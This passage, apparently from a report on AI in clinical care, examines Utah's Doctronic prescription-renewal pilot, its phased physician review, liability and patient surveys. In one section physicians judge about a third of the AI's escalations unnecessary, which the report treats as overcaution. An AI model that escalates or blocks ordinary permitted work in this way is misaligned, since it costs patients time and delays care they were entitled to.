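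Evidence from other studies is mostly weaker. The same review of referral uptake included six studies, of which only the Rwandan trial and ACCESS were randomized. A second review, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, includes an American study by Dow in which AI assisted human graders. Within three months, 35.5 percent of the patients who had the AI-assisted screening attended a follow-up appointment, compared with 12 percent of the others. The benefit may therefore persist when a human is involved, though patients were not randomly assigned and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

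A larger trial in Tanzania should show the effect of delay more clearly. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a plan to randomize 2,364 people. Half will get the AI's result and counseling immediately. The rest will get their results and counseling by phone after a person grades their photographs, typically two to four weeks later. The main outcome counts only people who have disease that needs a referral, so a healthy person's needless trip to the hospital will not count as a success.

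## A deployed system: AI prescription renewals in Utah

People in Utah can renew some prescriptions by answering questions from an AI system called Doctronic. Under the state's plan for the pilot, physicians first check every renewal before the pharmacy receives it, then check every renewal afterward, and finally check only a sample. This shift from early to late review would take place in ordinary care rather than a trial.

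Laws normally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah could make an exception because its "regulatory sandbox", as Perrone (2026) calls it in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, lets officials waive rules for companies testing AI. The company, also called Doctronic, signed a 12-month agreement with the state in October 2025. Renewals began that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the state announced the pilot in January. The agreement allowed one extension of up to a year, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still described the service as running in November 2026.

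### How a renewal works

The signed text, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the steps for a renewal, which costs the patient $4. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or prescription label. The software compares this with prescription records held by Surescripts. It then asks what the drug is for, how well it works, whether she has new side effects, what else she takes, and what has changed in her health. If guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it sends the request to a physician.

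The list of eligible drugs has 192 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctronic can only renew what a licensed professional has already prescribed. It cannot change the treatment or renew controlled substances.

The patient must consent to taking part and can ask for a human physician at any point, which is roughly the right to refuse AI that Ploug and Holm want. The company must also tell her that she is dealing with an AI, how it will use her data and where to complain. But it does not have to tell her whether a physician will check her renewal before it goes out, so she may not know which kind of review she is accepting.

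### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | When physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterward |

In every phase, physicians also decide the cases that the system escalates.

The agreement counts patients and does not mention drug classes, but other accounts describe a count by class. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to renew at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes before phase one could end. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* also describes a count by class, but says the AI works alone in each class as soon as that class reaches 250. The drug list sorts the drugs into nine classes, and the director of the state's AI office can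 amend the plan in writing, so regulators may have adopted a stricter count after the agreement was signed.

At 250 renewals in each of nine classes, physicians check 2,250 renewals beforehand, compared with 250 patients under the agreement as written. But the classes are broad. The cardiovascular class includes both amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms and can be dangerous in the wrong patient. Good results on 250 renewals of blood pressure pills would be weak evidence that the system can renew flecainide safely.

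Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. This is the most recent clear report of the phase, though the company had said it expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare also says that 10 percent of cases are checked in phase two, but the agreement requires checking all of them, which patients would have good reason to prefer.

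The timing of the later checks is also unclear. The agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two, although the state has said they will happen soon after the prescription is issued. A physician who reviews a prescription the next day can phone the patient when they have taken only a pill or two. In phase three, the sampling is monthly, so a patient could finish a 30-day supply before anyone reviews the prescription.

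### What the first results show

In May 2026, the state published data from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and 69 percent of the escalations. Out of every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

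| AI's decision | Physician's response | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as lab results | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Thought the AI was overly cautious | 9 |

The company prefers a higher figure, 97 percent agreement. It calculated this by asking a second physician about the cases in which the first wanted more information, and counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. No second physician seems to have reviewed the renewals that the first approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

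Both figures depend on the information the AI gathered. If it failed to ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention it, the reviewer might approve a renewal she would have stopped after talking to the patient. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and were judging a decision the AI had already made, so automation bias could have raised their agreement.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. The state was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98 percent of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Agreement of 91 or 97 percent would fall short of the first threshold, though the two pilots may count agreement differently.

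Later figures are less favorable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state for January through September, and the public radio station KUER published them on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern.

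Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is about a quarter at most, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that recommends renewal 72 percent of the time. The 2,317 may include people who gave up partway, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list. If the system cannot match a patient to the prescription, for example, it gives her only an email address for technical support. The effect on access depends heavily on what happened to the other requests, since patients who left with nothing were no better off than before, while those whose requests went to a physician that afternoon lost little.

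The 13 disputed renewals are roughly consistent with the earlier 97 percent figure, which leaves 3 percent that neither physician approved. If all 13 were among the 600 or so renewals the AI completed, they make up a little over 2 percent. In phase one, a physician could stop each of them before the patient got the drug. In phase three, a random check of 5 to 10 percent of renewals would find, on average, about one of the 13, and only after the pharmacy had the prescription.

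Physicians thought that about a third of the AI's escalations were unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The state's AI office says it would eventually like the system to be less overcautious but is not in a hurry. An unnecessary escalation takes up the patient's time, but it also gives her more choice by putting her in touch with someone who can change her treatment.

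### What a renewal keeps open, and what it skips

Running out of a drug can end a treatment that the patient wanted to continue. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) lists reducing such lapses as a main aim of the pilot. Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. For a man in one of those counties who takes his last blood pressure pill on a Friday night, an automated renewal preserves an option he was about to lose, much as prompt treatment would for the woman with the stroke.

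A Utah pharmacist can already give him an emergency refill for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, if the drug is not a controlled substance. The pharmacist can also measure his blood pressure, which Doctronic cannot do (Drug Topics, 2026). But an emergency refill only delays the problem if he has no doctor to see next month.

An automated renewal skips the chance to stop, switch or adjust the drug. Suppose a woman has taken sertraline, an antidepressant on the list, for two years. It controls her depression, but since the first month it has reduced her interest in sex. Doctronic asks about new side effects, and this one is old, so she may not mention it. She then gets another 90 days of the same drug. A doctor who asked whether she was happy with it could have suggested a lower dose, another antidepressant, or a plan for coming off it.

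If she does mention the problem, Doctronic cannot offer any of these, because it is not allowed to change treatment. It can only renew the drug or pass her to a physician. The ban makes the system safer, but it also makes her options depend on whether her answers trigger an escalation.

However, many ordinary renewals skip the same conversation. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without speaking to any of the patients. For a patient at such a clinic, Doctronic's questions could be more thorough than what she had before. The agreement also sets a limit, which varies by drug, on how many times a patient can renew before she has to see a clinician in person or by video. This limit protects the woman on sertraline more than a physician's check of her renewal would, because a physician reviewing a stable patient on a suitable dose has no obvious reason to call her.

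### The licensing board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that without this decision, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years."

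The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's history has changed after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the system asks the questions a doctor would ask. They mainly argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was still approving every renewal.

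That is a good answer about phase one, but it does not help much with the later phases, which are the reason for having a pilot. The state says each phase must show consistent safety before the next begins, but this leaves open how it will judge safety without a numerical threshold. The requirement also does not address suboptimal therapy, since a patient can be safe on a drug that she would exchange for another if somebody asked her.

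The board describes renewals as they ought to be. Patients would lose a great deal from moving doctors' review later if doctors really reassessed them at each refill, but much less if doctors only clicked "approve". Neither the letter nor the reply includes data on how often Utah doctors change a prescription at renewal, which would help to settle the disagreement. Officials and the board have since set up a joint working group.

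### Three options for health records

On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a memorandum on whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record. Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has received, but not her kidney function, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital note saying that a doctor stopped one of them. The Office concedes that such gaps matter most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It considered three options:

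| | What Doctronic must do | What the patient can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A. Hard requirement | Obtain the record, or give the patient a free video appointment | Either one, but not both if she wants a renewal |
| B. Encouragement | Recommend the record or the appointment, and note why she declines | Both |
| C. No change | Nothing new | Nothing new to refuse |

The Office chose B. It reasoned that A would add little safety and would exclude people who have no regular doctor or whose doctor's records Doctronic cannot retrieve. By one estimate, about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular doctor.

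This overstates what A would take away. A patient with no record anywhere could still have the free appointment, which would give Doctronic its own record of her. She would lose the chance to renew without ever talking to anyone. That is a real loss for someone who works shifts, has a poor internet connection or does not want to discuss her antidepressant with a stranger. But she would need only one conversation, and in it she could ask about alternatives that the automated renewal leaves out.

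Option B respects a patient's right to decline the record check. She may have good reasons, such as not wanting a company to hold her therapy notes. But her refusal is informed only if she knows what information the system will lack. The memorandum requires Doctronic to recommend the check and to ask why she declined, but not to tell her this. Doctronic could do so in one sentence, such as "Without your record, we cannot check your kidney tests."

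The Office wants to collect patients' reasons for declining, such as privacy, seeing no clinical need, having no previous doctor, and technical barriers. Patients who cite privacy or no clinical need have made a choice, but those without a previous doctor or with technical barriers could not have had what they "declined". If most refusals are of the second kind, option B is protecting access more than autonomy, and better record systems might remove the need for the trade-off. Seeing no clinical need is a worrying reason, because patients with early kidney disease often feel well.

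#### Do the listed drugs need blood tests?

The Office argues against A on the grounds that the drug list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, so a record would add little for the remaining drugs. Critics disagree. Nonalgorithmic names two drugs on the list that need blood tests for safe use: levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure.

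The memorandum itself supports the critics. Its explanation of why records are valuable mentions kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins, and both kinds of drug are on the list. It also proposes that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill.

The two sides may mean different things by "routine". The list leaves out warfarin and lithium, whose doses depend on regular blood tests, while a stable patient on levothyroxine may need only an occasional one. On that reading the exclusion is real, but it does not support the Office's conclusion. A patient without a regular doctor is likely to miss an occasional test, and neither Surescripts nor her own answers would reliably reveal that she had missed it.

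The Office proposed removing flecainide from the list and adding safeguards for other riskier drugs. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all prevent blood clots, would answer questions about bleeding before every refill. They would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year after that. Doctronic would also need current lab results before renewing a prescription. The right to decline in option B would therefore be more limited for these patients, since they couldn't get a renewal without sharing lab results.

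Timing review this way seems better than counting to 250, because it depends on how quickly a drug can become wrong for a patient rather than on how much experience the system has. The visits would also give patients a regular chance to ask whether they still want the treatment.

### Who answers for a renewal

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi published a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, which Nonalgorithmic summarizes. They found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to lab results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. This is a particular problem in the late phases, when the state relies on automatic escalation to bring difficult cases to a physician. The software may not escalate a case that is difficult because a blood test is missing. Phase one has the same problem if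 the reviewer sees only what the AI collected, but she can at least notice that a test is missing and ask for it.

They also argue that a patient knows whom to blame when a doctor wrongly renews a drug, but that an automated renewal spreads responsibility among the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. They report that those terms deny any physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration.

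The state had objected to some of this in its May memorandum. The company said in its terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and it limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months for the cap to exceed $200. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Jaiswal and colleagues still described a cap in August, although they may have read the terms before any change.

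The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says courts have not yet settled who is liable in such cases. She also considers most of the listed drugs low risk, and worries more that the use of AI will spread beyond what people first agreed to. Liability matters more the later clinicians review prescriptions, because once a patient has taken the wrong drug, compensation may be the only remedy left.

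The agreement also exempts Doctronic's AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The system logs its decisions for review, but a patient who wants a doctor's opinion on her renewal may have little documentation to show the doctor.

### When nobody authorizes the individual case

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale for how much authority an AI has over a clinical task:

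- **A0:** it gives information.
- **A1:** it gives advice.
- **A2:** it prepares an action, and a human authorizes each case before it happens.
- **A3:** it acts within set limits without authorization of each case.
- **A4:** it manages care and adapts as it goes.

Phase one fits A2, since Doctronic prepares the prescription and a physician releases it, much as the overseers released g-AMIE's messages. Phase two fits A3, because a physician still reads every case but only after the prescription has gone out. Phase three is also A3, with physicians reviewing a tenth of renewals or less. On this scale, the important change is between phases one and two, when a physician can no longer refuse a renewal before the patient has the drug, even though the number of reviews falls most between phases two and three. The pilot falls short of A4 because Doctronic is not allowed to change doses.

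Liu and Liu require the authorization at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. In phase one, the authorization is clearly explicit and specific to the case, but it is informed only if the physician has the information she needs, which Jaiswal and colleagues doubt.

After phase one, the pharmacist is the last professional who can stop a renewal that the system did not escalate. Doctronic must label its renewals as coming from an AI, and any pharmacist can send one to a company physician. The patient can still ask for a physician, but she has to think to do so herself.

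The name on the prescription may also mislead the patient. The agreement protects providers from discipline if they rely on the AI and their only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. A prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never looked at it, and a patient who saw the name could reasonably assume that someone had checked. Parsons and Rodman would be unlikely to call this owning the decision.

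### What one pilot can show

The pilot can show whether the software works in practice and how often physicians agree with it, but it is less able to show that the system is safe. The company reports no adverse events, but if the AI completed about 600 renewals, a serious problem that affects one in every 200 could still, by chance, not have occurred. The agreement also requires the company to report only the harms it learns of. A patient who bleeds two months after a renewal may tell her local hospital but not Doctronic.

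The pilot also has no comparison group, so it cannot show that patients are better off. After about three months, the state acknowledged in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit and had put off most measurements of benefit until later phases. Doctronic says many people come back to renew other drugs. They presumably find the service convenient, but people who choose an online service may differ from others, and some would have got their pills anyway.

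The state is increasing its scrutiny. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing Doctronic's data and that in October Utah announced outside evaluators, along with new pilots in areas such as acne care. Independent reviewers can correct for the company evaluating its own work, but they cannot supply the missing comparison.

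The move from phase one to phase two would be a good opportunity to compare physician review before and after a renewal reaches the pharmacy, because the timing of review is supposed to be the main difference between the phases. For the lower-risk drugs, the state could randomly assign renewals to one or the other. It could count how many patients ran out of pills while waiting, and how many had their drug stopped, switched or adjusted. A short survey could ask whether patients knew they had those choices. The pilot's published benchmarks track approvals, agreement, escalations, speed and satisfaction, but none of these outcomes, so the renewal for the woman on sertraline could score well on all of them.

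## Surveys and interviews: what patients and clinicians want from review

Utah plans to let an AI renew prescriptions before a physician has checked them, but most Americans seem to want a clinician to have the final say. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* that more than half of US adults in a November 2026 Gallup poll were comfortable with AI tools making diagnosis and treatment decisions, provided a clinician could review and override them. Both early and late review could meet that condition.

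### Comfort that depends on a clinician

*蓋洛普最新民調* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Gallup poll of more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 primary care clinicians. Nearly half of the adults said a clinician's involvement would make them much more comfortable with AI, and it mattered more to them than privacy or cost. Without a clinician, their trust in AI fell sharply for tasks such as choosing drugs and reading scans.

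*Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36 percent of clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the patients' own figure. This gap may overstate how badly clinicians misjudged their patients. If Gallup asked clinicians about AI decisions in general, but asked patients about decisions a clinician could override, the difference in wording would explain part of the gap.

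Other surveys suggest that wording matters a great deal. Medical Economics' *Most Americans trust AI-generated health information, study says* reports that 36 percent of Americans in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey were comfortable with AI in clinical decisions, the same figure as the clinicians' estimate. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026)). Someone could easily answer yes to Gallup's question and no to Pew's, because Gallup's specified that a doctor could still step in, while "relied on" suggests that the doctor has stopped checking.

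The surveys also show different trends. Vaidya reports that patients are becoming more comfortable with AI making these decisions. But in a survey for Ohio State University's medical center, the share of adults open to AI as part of their care fell from 52 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in January 2026, according to *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* from Becker's. People may be growing more comfortable with supervised AI but less open to AI in general, or the results may differ because the surveys asked different questions.

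### A say over the AI, or over the treatment

Patients can't ask for a review of AI output if they don't know AI was used. In the June survey of 3,488 adults, 16 percent said a provider had used AI in their care, 37 percent said none had, and 46 percent weren't sure (Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). More than 80 percent of the 1,692 physicians in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI at work. Much of that use was for documentation and summaries, which patients would be unlikely to notice.

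Most people want to be told when a provider uses AI in their care. In one survey, about eight in ten said a provider should tell them when AI analyzes a scan or makes a diagnosis, and 64 percent said so even for ordering prescription refills. In the same survey, 53 percent felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care. Sixty-three percent wanted more say, and 21 percent were comfortable with the say they had.

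Ploug and Holm defend a right to refuse AI. That right would give these people what they ask for, but not necessarily more treatments to choose from.

People also worry about how AI will affect the conversations in which they learn about their options. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports from the same Pew survey that 47 percent expect AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors, while 10 percent expect it to improve them. The AMA found that physicians also worried most about patient privacy and the patient–physician relationship.

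Nearly half of the physicians the AMA surveyed said they would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. In effect, these physicians want early review, with themselves between the AI and the patient. One reason to want this is that a frightened patient may misread a wrong answer or act on it. But a man who waits a week for his urologist to explain a biopsy loses time he could have spent reading about surveillance. In the same survey, 88 percent of physicians were at least mildly concerned about losing skills because of AI, which would make them less able to review its results.

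### Doctors, risk calculators and AI

Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, compared reactions to three sources of advice: a doctor alone, a doctor using a risk calculator, and a doctor using AI. They surveyed 1,185 US adults in June and July 2024. Each participant read six scenarios, two for each source, about lung cancer, colon cancer, sepsis, depression, heart failure and a vaccine against a respiratory virus. In each, the doctor recommended one action, such as a biopsy or going home from the emergency room. Participants rated how likely they were to follow the advice and how much they trusted it. At the end, they chose the source they preferred for each condition.

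The top-ranked option differed across the three measures. Participants trusted a doctor alone most and a doctor with AI least. They were slightly more likely to follow a doctor with a calculator than a doctor with AI. If 80 out of 100 people would follow a doctor with a calculator, the estimated effect implies that about 77 would follow a doctor with AI, roughly the same as for a doctor alone. The effect on trust was larger. If 80 out of 100 would trust a doctor with a calculator, the estimates imply that about 84 would trust a doctor alone and 70 would trust a doctor with AI.

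Participants chose the calculator most often for every condition except depression, where slightly more chose a doctor alone. AI came last each time, with 18 to 21 percent. But Rossi and colleagues had told participants in the survey that risk calculators "can easily explain" their predictions and that AI "cannot always explain" its own. They acknowledge that these definitions probably influenced the results. Participants may therefore have preferred calculators largely because they wanted advice that someone can explain.

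The survey measures whether participants say they would follow the advice. That suits research on whether patients stick to treatment, but it is a poor measure of autonomy, because someone who says she would decline a colonoscopy may have understood the risk and decided against it. Participants also had only one recommended action to accept or turn down, so the survey can't show whether any of the three sources would have led them to consider an alternative.

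### What the 11 percent and 6 percent count

Rossi and colleagues also asked participants to describe, in their own words, any concerns about each source. Worries about patient-centeredness and autonomy made up 11 percent of the answers about doctors, 9 percent of those about risk calculators and 6 percent of those about AI. The category had three parts:

| What the answer was about | Doctors | Risk calculators | AI |
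|---|---|---|---|
| Making decisions together | 99 | 67 | 43 |
| Being included or keeping control | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Advice tailored to the person | 9 | 37 | 25 |
| Total | 125 of 1,182 | 109 of 1,176 | 69 of 1,172 |

Most of the 125 answers expressed a wish for doctor and patient to decide together, and only 17 asked explicitly for inclusion or control. The 11 percent is therefore not the share of people who think doctors threaten their autonomy. One participant complained about doctors "that they don't know what I need or want for my body". Answers about AI more often concerned personalization, such as whether it had enough data to fit its advice to the individual.

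About 40 percent of the answers about doctors and 31 percent of those about AI were blank or said there was nothing to add, and about 13 percent in each group were uninterpretable. Excluding these answers from the totals raises the figures to about 23 percent for doctors and 10 percent for AI. The gap remains, so it doesn't come from people having less to say about AI.

It may come partly from the coding, though. The researchers gave each answer only one code, so a person who wrote that she would never trust a machine to decide for her could have been counted under trust. That code covered 103 answers about AI but only 22 about doctors. Participants had also met many doctors but probably few clinical AI systems that they knew of, and people complain more specifically about what they have experienced.

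Even so, the answers suggest that a doctor's involvement is not always enough to protect a patient's choice. Some participants already felt that their doctors did not listen. Participants who reported more discrimination in medical settings trusted recommendations less overall. For them, a promise that a clinician will check the AI may be less reassuring than Gallup's average suggests.

### When the clinician and the AI disagree

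*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes the findings of Shared CAIRE, a British project in which researchers watched clinicians use decision support. The researchers devised six models, which varied in how much information and direction the AI gave. Experienced clinicians from the National Health Service each held three mock consultations with actors, using a different model each time. The diabetes specialists had to decide whether to move a patient to insulin, and the obstetricians whether to advise a caesarean. The AI was a prototype that only appeared to work by itself. The researchers interviewed the clinicians afterward and surveyed the actors.

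Clinicians and actors both worried about what happens when the AI and the clinician disagree, and both agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This combination could be bad for patients. Pozzi and colleagues argued that a disagreement can reveal a second reasonable treatment, but a doctor who expects to be blamed has a reason to resolve it before the patient hears of it. She might follow the AI to be safe, or not mention its recommendation.

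In one of the six models, the AI dealt directly with patients outside the consulting room, and the clinician later had to approve or veto its decisions. Lawton and colleagues warn that companies that simply add a clinician as a final checkpoint risk turning clinicians into "liability sinks", who absorb blame for choices other people made earlier.

A late choice between approval and veto is also too narrow for the patient. Suppose an AI tells a man with diabetes on Monday that he should start insulin, and his doctor approves or vetoes the recommendation on Wednesday. Either way, he doesn't learn about another drug he could try first or get a chance to say that he is afraid of injections. The physicians who oversaw g-AMIE similarly complained about having only two choices at the end of a case.

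Lawton and colleagues point out that an AI could bring relevant information to the clinician's attention without recommending anything, which would leave the options to her and the patient. This might reduce anchoring, although choosing which facts to highlight can also steer a decision. Shared CAIRE focused on clinicians, and its actors, like those in the g-AMIE study, had no personal stake in the treatment. The six models also differed in more than timing, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a clinician coming in late.

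### Where patients' preferences should enter

Mental health professionals in Sweden suggested asking about patients' wishes much earlier. Auf, Nygren and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Professionals’ perspectives on AI-driven decision support in young adult mental health*, analyzed interviews with 15 psychologists, nurses, welfare officers and a social worker, all of whom worked with people aged 18 to 30. One psychologist imagined a contact form that would let patients describe their symptoms and worries freely and would include the question "What help do you hope to get?" An AI would then help staff assess the answers. The patient would thus state a preference before the AI recommended anything, as McDougall wanted.

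Other suggestions were less clearly about choice. The professionals hoped AI could clarify patients' values and take account of whether they wanted care in person or online, but they also wanted it to detect how motivated a patient was to carry out a treatment. This could help a therapist suggest something realistic, but it could also narrow the patient's options. For example, if the software rated a depressed student as unmotivated, the clinic might never offer him a demanding therapy. Somebody would need to ask him, because depression itself can make people seem unmotivated.

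A nurse said one reason for human review at this first stage is that patients who want to die do not always write it, and a system that considers only the text could miss what an experienced reader would infer. This check has to happen quickly, however the later discussion of treatments is handled.

Auf and colleagues looked for 23 elements of shared decision-making in the interviews and found 15. Of the nine elements their framework treats as essential, the interviews mainly covered four: defining the problem, the patient's values, the professional's recommendations and follow-up. The four did not include presenting the options or discussing their pros and cons. This may reflect the interview questions, which were about AI and care in general, more than what the professionals valued. The interviews took place between October 2020 and February 2023, so most of the professionals had probably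 never used a modern chatbot.

### Asking about the moment of review

These results show that people want a clinician to check an AI's work, but they don't show when people want the check or what they would give up for it. A discrete-choice experiment could find out. In this method, researchers show people pairs of imagined services that differ in several features, and ask which they would choose. For example, the man with prostate cancer might see this pair:

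| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| When you hear the AI's recommendation | Today | In four days |
| When a urologist checks it | After you hear it | Before you hear it |
| Treatments the urologist explains | Three | One |

From many such choices, the researchers could estimate how much each feature matters. In a simple model, a service's value is *aE* − *bD* + *cN*, where *E* is 1 for early review and 0 for late review, *D* is the number of days the patient waits, and *N* is the number of reasonable treatments explained. Suppose the estimates were *a* = 1.2, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.6. Early review would then be worth four days of waiting (1.2 ÷ 0.3), and hearing about one more treatment would be worth two (0.6 ÷ 0.3). A would score 1.8 and B would score 0.6. He would choose A, despite preferring early review, because it explains more treatments and has no wait.

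The third feature matters because "I want a doctor to check it" can mean several things. One person wants fewer mistakes, another wants somebody to blame, and a third wants to talk through the alternatives. If *a* turned out to be large and *c* close to zero, people would mainly want the check itself. A urologist who approved surgery without mentioning surveillance would then satisfy them, even though the review had not given them more options.

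The answers would also depend on the illness. Someone who tells a pollster that a clinician should check everything first may not be thinking of emergencies such as a stroke.

People may not act the way they say they would when asked about imagined care. Healthcare Dive describes 2019 experiments in which researchers at Boston University told some students that a doctor would diagnose them and others that a computer would. Forty percent of the first group chose to go ahead, compared with 26 percent of the second. Choosing whether to go ahead is closer to a real decision than rating one's comfort, but most students are not seriously ill. A patient in pain might accept a computer more readily, or might want a doctor even more.

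Experience can change people's minds too, as it did for the Boston patients who chatted with AMIE. A choice experiment would therefore be most useful with people who are about to face the decision, such as men newly diagnosed with localized prostate cancer. Researchers could follow these men through their appointments and record when each wanted his urologist to step in, which treatments he heard about, and which he chose.
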